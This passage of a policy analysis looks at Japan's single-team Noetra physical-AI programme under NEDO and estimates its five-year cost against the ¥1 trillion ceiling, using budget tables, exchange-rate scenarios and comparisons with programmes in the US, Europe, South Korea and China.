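NEDO required each proposal to cover the whole project, from the basic language model to physical AI, along with the accompanying research, so a smaller developer couldn't bid for only the video or robotics part. Applicants had just over four weeks to submit a proposal. Preferred Networks, which might have led a rival bid, is instead investing in Noetra and taking part in its project (Preferred Networks, 2026).

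Noetra's programme accounts for 77% of the government's initial AI budget for fiscal 2026, which was ¥502.7 billion according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. South Korea, by contrast, chose five teams for its national model project in 2025 and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in stages.

One reasonable argument for a single team is that few people in Japan have trained a large model, and splitting them between rivals could leave every team short. IDC also considers Noetra technically sound because it brings together the leaders behind SoftBank's Sarashina and Preferred Networks' PLaMo. The state funds other approaches too. The Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, a summary of robotics policy, includes support for GENIAC and for AIRoA's robot model, which is due to have an open-source test version around June 2027. But a robot-control model couldn't easily replace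 Noetra's general one.

Computing power is a poor reason to have only one team, because half of the planned facility could still train a sparse trillion-parameter model within a few days. The shortage of people is a better reason, but it has to be weighed against NEDO's weaker position in the reviews. NEDO could stop funding the weaker of two teams and continue with the other, whereas ending the contract with Noetra as the only team would stop the programme, at least until NEDO found a replacement. NEDO would still have the machines and the software, but the engineers who know how to use them would return to SoftBank, NEC and Preferred Networks.

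Two teams could have competed on rented GPUs until late 2027, before the facility opens, with the better one getting the new machines. NEDO could still do something similar by offering a small part of the later budget to outside developers who beat Noetra's model on a particular task, such as understanding factory video. That would cost little compared with the facility and give the reviewers a Japanese alternative to compare with Noetra.

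## Whether one trillion yen covers the cost

One trillion yen would cover Noetra's five-year plan if Nvidia's racks sell near the bottom of current price estimates and Noetra finds an inexpensive building. At the top of those estimates, it would fall well short. A line-by-line budget totals ¥0.8 trillion to ¥1.55 trillion, and Nikkei Asia's November figure is higher, at ¥1.8 trillion.

### Three costs that are easy to confuse

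The cost of a final training run is the price of GPU time for one successful run. At an assumed ¥500 per hour for an H100-class GPU, that run would cost ¥0.8 billion to ¥1.3 billion for a model built like Kimi K2 and about ¥31 billion for a dense trillion-parameter model.

A development programme costs much more, because it also pays for experiments, failed runs, data and several years of salaries. A data centre is a separate investment that can serve many programmes, and the building lasts for decades.

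The low figures reported for Chinese models are for final training runs. CNBC reported in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, cost $4.6 million to train, or about ¥0.7 billion. Moonshot's founder replied that this wasn't an official number. DeepSeek put the GPU time for its V3 model at $5.6 million and stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much.

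Noetra's public money has to pay for a development programme and, it appears, most or all of a data centre.

### Hardware prices

NVIDIA announced the facility in July without giving a price, and METI's budget sheet lists the first year's ¥387.3 billion as a single grant to NEDO, with no breakdown, so outside estimates are the best guide to the cost.

Tom's Hardware cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,000 per Rubin GPU, or about $1.5 billion for 27,500. It also reports quotes of $5 million to $7 million for a complete rack, or $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion for all 382. The rack price is the better basis for a budget because the GPUs can't work without the processors, memory and links around them.

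Noetra will also need storage, spare parts and a network between the racks. If these add 15% to the cheapest racks, the hardware comes to about $80,000 per GPU. South Korea's government budgeted roughly the same amount per GPU in 2025, with ₩1.46 trillion for about 13,000 Nvidia GPUs. Most of those were from the older Blackwell generation, so the low case is a little optimistic for newer chips.

The exchange rate in this budget is ¥160 per dollar. Chen converted ¥1 trillion to $6.2 billion in July, which implies ¥161.

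### Building and electricity

A low estimate for the building comes from SoftBank's Tomakomai project, whose reported cost of ¥65 billion works out at ¥1.3 billion per megawatt if that sum covers only the first 50 megawatts. A high estimate comes from the consultancy Turner & Townsend, which put data-centre construction in Tokyo at about $15 per watt in 2025, or roughly ¥2.3 billion per megawatt at that year's exchange rate.

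An old factory can provide a cheap building for a data centre. KDDI bought its part of the Sharp site in Sakai for ¥10 billion, according to Cloud Watch, but that price doesn't include the AI data centre's cooling and electrical work. A building that already has power also saves time. Mingtiandi cites waits of three to five years for power in Osaka and eight to ten in Tokyo, and SoftBank says a data centre of Tomakomai's size typically takes about five years from concept to completion. Noetra may therefore have to pay extra for a site that already has a power connection to meet its 14-month schedule.

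Noetra could also lease the building. At an assumed ¥25,000 per kilowatt per month, 140 megawatts would cost about ¥116 billion until March 2031, and the owner would bear the cost after that.

At full load, the facility would use about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 3.4 billion between July 2028 and March 2031, so each extra yen per kilowatt-hour adds ¥3.4 billion. The low case assumes ¥18 per kilowatt-hour and the high case ¥28. The high price is plausible. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), the minister said in June that the situation in the Middle East was driving up electricity rates. Even at that price, electricity remains a small part of the total.

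### A five-year budget

All amounts are in billions of yen.

| Item | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 306 | 428 | 382 racks at $5 million or $7 million |
| Network, storage and spares | 46 | 128 | 15% or 30% of the rack price |
| Building and cooling | 182 | 322 | 140 MW at ¥1.3 billion or ¥2.3 billion per MW |
| Electricity | 49 | 94 | 33 months, at 80% load and ¥18 or full load and ¥28 |
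| Maintenance | 25 | 59 | 3% or 5% of the rack price per year |
| Rented computing | 16 | 90 | September 2026 to June 2028: 2,000 GPUs at ¥500 per hour or 8,000 at ¥700 |
| Noetra's staff | 14 | 54 | 4.5 years: 150 people at ¥20 million a year or 400 at ¥30 million |
| AIST's research | 10 | 40 | A guess, since AIST's share is not public |
| Data | 10 | 62 | 500,000 or 3 million hours of recordings at ¥20,500 per hour |
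| Overhead | 66 | 128 | NEDO's usual 10% |
| Consumption tax | 72 | 140 | 10% of everything above |
| **Total** | **796** | **1,545** | |

The data price is based on the funding and collection goal in AIRoA's job advertisement *Senior Research Scientist Robotics*, and the real price could be higher. The cost of AIST's research is also hard to estimate. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that the research involves 13 research institutions, including Oxford and Cambridge.

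The racks, network and building make up about four fifths of the low case before overhead and tax, and about two thirds of the high case. Staff and data together make up less than a tenth in either case. In the low case, doubling the pay of every Noetra engineer would cost less than 20 racks.

Overhead and tax together add 21% to every purchase. If NEDO paid no overhead on the racks and network, it would save ¥39 billion in the low case and ¥61 billion in the high case. Leasing the building would save another ¥250 billion in the high case. Even with both savings, the high-case total would be about ¥1.23 trillion, so getting down to the ceiling would require cheaper racks or fewer of them.

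The low case leaves about ¥200 billion for unexpected costs. In the high case, Noetra would need about ¥290 billion in each of the four years after fiscal 2026, nearly twice the ¥153 billion a year that the ceiling allows. Neither case includes the cost of replacing chips or running the finished model for outside users.

The budget also includes the cost of chips and a building that will outlast the programme. Selling or leasing them in 2031 would reduce the eventual cost to taxpayers, but it wouldn't help Noetra pay its suppliers in 2028.

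### What a weaker yen would do

The yen has already weakened since the planning stage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPUs and Fujitsu Arm CPUs will power Japan's next $750M zetta-scale* (2025) converts the ¥110 billion budget of the planned FugakuNEXT supercomputer to $740 million, which implies a rate of about ¥149 per dollar in August 2025.

In the next table, only the costs of the racks, network, storage and maintenance change, along with the overhead and tax on them. Totals are again in billions of yen.

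| Yen per dollar | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 765 | 1,494 |
| 160 | 796 | 1,545 |
| 180 | 853 | 1,638 |
| 200 | 910 | 1,731 |

Each further ¥10 fall against the dollar adds about ¥28 billion in the low case and ¥47 billion in the high case. These are serious increases, but the low case would not pass ¥1 trillion until the yen fell to around 230 to the dollar. Rack prices matter more, because an extra $1 million per rack adds ¥91 billion to ¥106 billion. The table somewhat understates the currency risk, since a weaker yen would also raise the price of imported fuel and some cooling equipment.

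Noetra could remove much of the currency risk with a forward contract, an agreement to buy dollars later at a rate fixed now. As long as Japanese interest rates are below American ones, dollars cost slightly less yen under a forward contract than at today's rate. But Noetra needs to know how many racks it will buy and when it will pay, and NEDO would have to accept the contract.

METI has already recognised this risk in the third round of GENIAC, which it runs with NEDO. The rules let applicants allow for future currency movements when they budget for rented computing, as long as they state the exchange rate they assume.

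### Why Nikkei Asia's figure is higher

According to 孙墨, Nikkei Asia attributed the rise from ¥1 trillion to ¥1.8 trillion to soaring memory prices and the weak yen. It expected procurement costs to keep rising and relayed a view that the original estimate was too optimistic.

The third explanation probably accounts for a good part of the increase. The yen's fall from ¥149 to ¥160 per dollar adds only ¥31–51 billion. For rack prices alone to add ¥800 billion, each rack would have to cost at least $7.5 million more, which exceeds the highest price Tom's Hardware reported for an entire rack.

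A total of ¥1.8 trillion is still plausible. The high case reaches it if racks cost about $9.4 million each, a third more than the top quote. Each rack contains about 75 terabytes of memory across its GPUs and CPUs, so a memory price increase of roughly $32 per gigabyte would raise the rack price that much. That increase is large, since the fast memory in AI chips sold for very roughly $10 to $20 per gigabyte in 2025, but a severe shortage could cause it. Nikkei Asia's figure may also include items that this budget leaves out.

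If the ceiling stays at ¥1 trillion, Noetra can shrink the facility. With high-case prices and unchanged spending on staff, data and rented computing, it could afford about 15,500 GPUs, or just under 13,000 at $9.4 million per rack.

The government could raise the ceiling instead. In its growth strategy, it expects ¥10.5 trillion of public and private investment in physical AI by fiscal 2040, according to 孙墨, so ¥1.8 trillion for one company would be about 17% of that total. The state would pay almost all of any increase unless the shareholders agreed to pay much more.

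### What the first year's money can buy

At $5 million each, all 382 racks would cost about ¥370 billion with overhead and tax, just under the ¥383.4 billion that one applicant could request for fiscal 2026, the first year, under NEDO's call for proposals. At $7 million each, that amount would cover 283 racks, about three quarters of those planned, and leave nothing for other work. The closeness of the $5 million estimate to the funding limit may be a coincidence, but it supports IDC's view that most of the money is for infrastructure.

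Noetra can't install any of those racks by March 2027, because construction only starts in April. Rented GPUs, salaries, AIST's research and data would cost roughly ¥12 billion to ¥60 billion by then. The other ¥320 billion or more has to go toward advance payments for equipment or a building, or remain available for the following year.

Ordering early would protect Noetra from further price rises and secure it a place in the queue. Other governments want the same chips. Son's *Bae Kyung-hoon to ask Jensen Huang for Vera Rubin GPU supply* quotes South Korea's science minister as expecting some delay and planning to ask for priority.

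Taking delivery early would be a mistake, because chips that arrived in mid-2027 would sit in storage for a year while newer ones came on the market. A deposit could instead fix the price for batches delivered from early 2028, although Nvidia might charge more for the right to cancel later batches.

### How the sum compares with other programmes

The programme is very large for Japan. Its first-year budget alone is nearly twice the ¥196.9 billion that the Cabinet Office says the whole government spent on AI in fiscal 2025. IDC calculates that it equals more than half of Japan's entire AI infrastructure market in 2025.

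American companies spend far more. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of combined capital spending for the year. At that rate, they would spend Noetra's five-year ceiling in about three days. Much of their equipment runs finished products for customers, though, so a developer's research budget is a closer comparison. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, slightly more than Noetra's ceiling for five years. OpenAI's spending has almost certainly grown since.

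The table uses ¥160 per dollar and assumes ¥185 per euro and ₩9 per yen.

| Programme | Amount in yen | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Four US cloud companies | 118 trillion | Capital spending in 2026 |
| EU AI gigafactories | 3.7 trillion | Planned public and private money for up to five sites |
| OpenAI | 1.1 trillion | Six months of research and development in 2025 |
| **Noetra and AIST** | **1 trillion** | **Ceiling for five years** |
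| DeepSeek | 260 billion | Outside estimate of its servers |
| South Korea, GPU purchase | 160 billion | About 13,000 GPUs |
| FugakuNEXT | Over 110 billion | Development of a supercomputer |
| South Korea, national models | 60 billion | Support for competing teams, five at the start |
| OpenEuroLLM | 7 billion | Open models for European languages |

South Korea's GPU purchase and model project total about ¥220 billion, less than a quarter of Noetra's ceiling. Korean companies also spend their own money on models, and the government can buy more GPUs later. Still, the comparison suggests a state can support several serious teams for much less than ¥1 trillion.

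Unlike Japan, Europe funds model development and hardware separately. OpenEuroLLM, an alliance of universities, companies and computing centres, has a budget of only €37.4 million because it mostly uses existing public supercomputers. The gigafactory programme covers hardware, with about 100,000 chips planned for each site. The Next Web contrasts this repeatedly delayed programme with Japan's, which has a named operator and first-year funding.

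### The case that the sum is too small

Kazuo Hiyane of the Mitsubishi Research Institute, a Tokyo think tank, argued in November that fewer than 30,000 GPUs are far from enough to develop a trillion-parameter model for physical AI. According to 孙墨's account, Hiyane says Noetra needs GPUs to process video, label it with language models, generate synthetic data and run simulations, as well as to train the model. He also says it should set aside more for Japanese developers who want to adapt the model. If the budget is fixed and prices rise, Noetra will have to do all of this with fewer GPUs.

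Hiyane is right that the final run is a poor measure of what Noetra needs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released accounted for a minority of this. Developers find better designs by running experiments, and a company with fifty times the computing power can run many more of them.

Whether one trillion yen is "far from enough" depends on the goal. One pass over 100 million hours of video would take about 76 days, less than a tenth of the facility's time before March 2031. Noetra could give a third of its capacity to other developers, spend several months on labelling and synthetic data, and still have more than a year for experiments. That is a reasonable programme for building a capable model, but not enough to keep up with OpenAI or Google.

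Noetra's model would also have to compete with free foreign open models. If it is a year behind them in general ability, the main return on the trillion yen will be experience.

### The case that it is ample for a narrower aim

The Next Web argues that Japan wants to put AI into machines it already knows how to make rather than build a frontier laboratory, and that this is a narrower and more plausible bet. METI's plan to match open models first and specialise later, set out in NEDO's February slides, fits this reading.

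Akazawa took a similar position at the June press conference, when a journalist asked whether people might see a purely Japanese model as less competitive than American or Chinese ones. The minister said developers and users in Japan would get the model and some might use it in business abroad, but didn't promise that it would match the foreign models. Earlier, Akazawa had said that Japan's "playing field is where big data is available", giving examples such as care for older people, disaster response and the decommissioning of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

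Chinese developers have shown that a strong general model can be built for less than American companies spend. At the end of 2025, seven months before Moonshot released Kimi K3, Chinese media reported that the company had more than 10 billion yuan (about ¥240 billion) in cash. Noetra's first-year budget alone is considerably larger, although Moonshot's cash balance is not a measure of its total spending, and the company has rented much of its computing power.

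A facility with a quarter of the planned GPUs, about 6,900, would reduce the cost of the whole five-year programme to between ¥0.24 trillion and ¥0.61 trillion. Noetra could still train a model like K2 in a few days. Even at the high-case prices, the ¥390 billion left under the ceiling would pay for almost 16 million more hours of robot recordings at AIRoA's target price, far more than anyone in Japan currently plans to collect.

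### The assumption that divides the two cases

The disagreement is mainly about whether good data from real workplaces can make up for a weaker general model. If it can, Noetra needs only a competent base model and should spend much more on data. Otherwise, a manufacturer will do better by adding its own data to the best foreign model available, and Noetra has to stay close to the leaders to be useful.

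The evidence is mixed. AIRoA-0's results suggest that a developer focused on one kind of task can do well without a huge budget, but Noetra's model has a much broader purpose. The PLaMo comparison is less encouraging, because local data gave a clear advantage only in Japanese writing.

NEDO could test the assumption before it pays for the full facility. It could train two open models, one clearly stronger than the other, on the same factory recordings and compare them on tasks from factories that neither has seen. If the weaker model nearly catches up, it would be better to buy a quarter of the GPUs and spend much more on data. If the gap stays wide, ¥1 trillion is probably too little for a model that companies would choose over a foreign one, and the state would have to decide whether to spend more or build on foreign models. The test would use a few hundred rented GPUs for some weeks and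 cost well under ¥1 billion.
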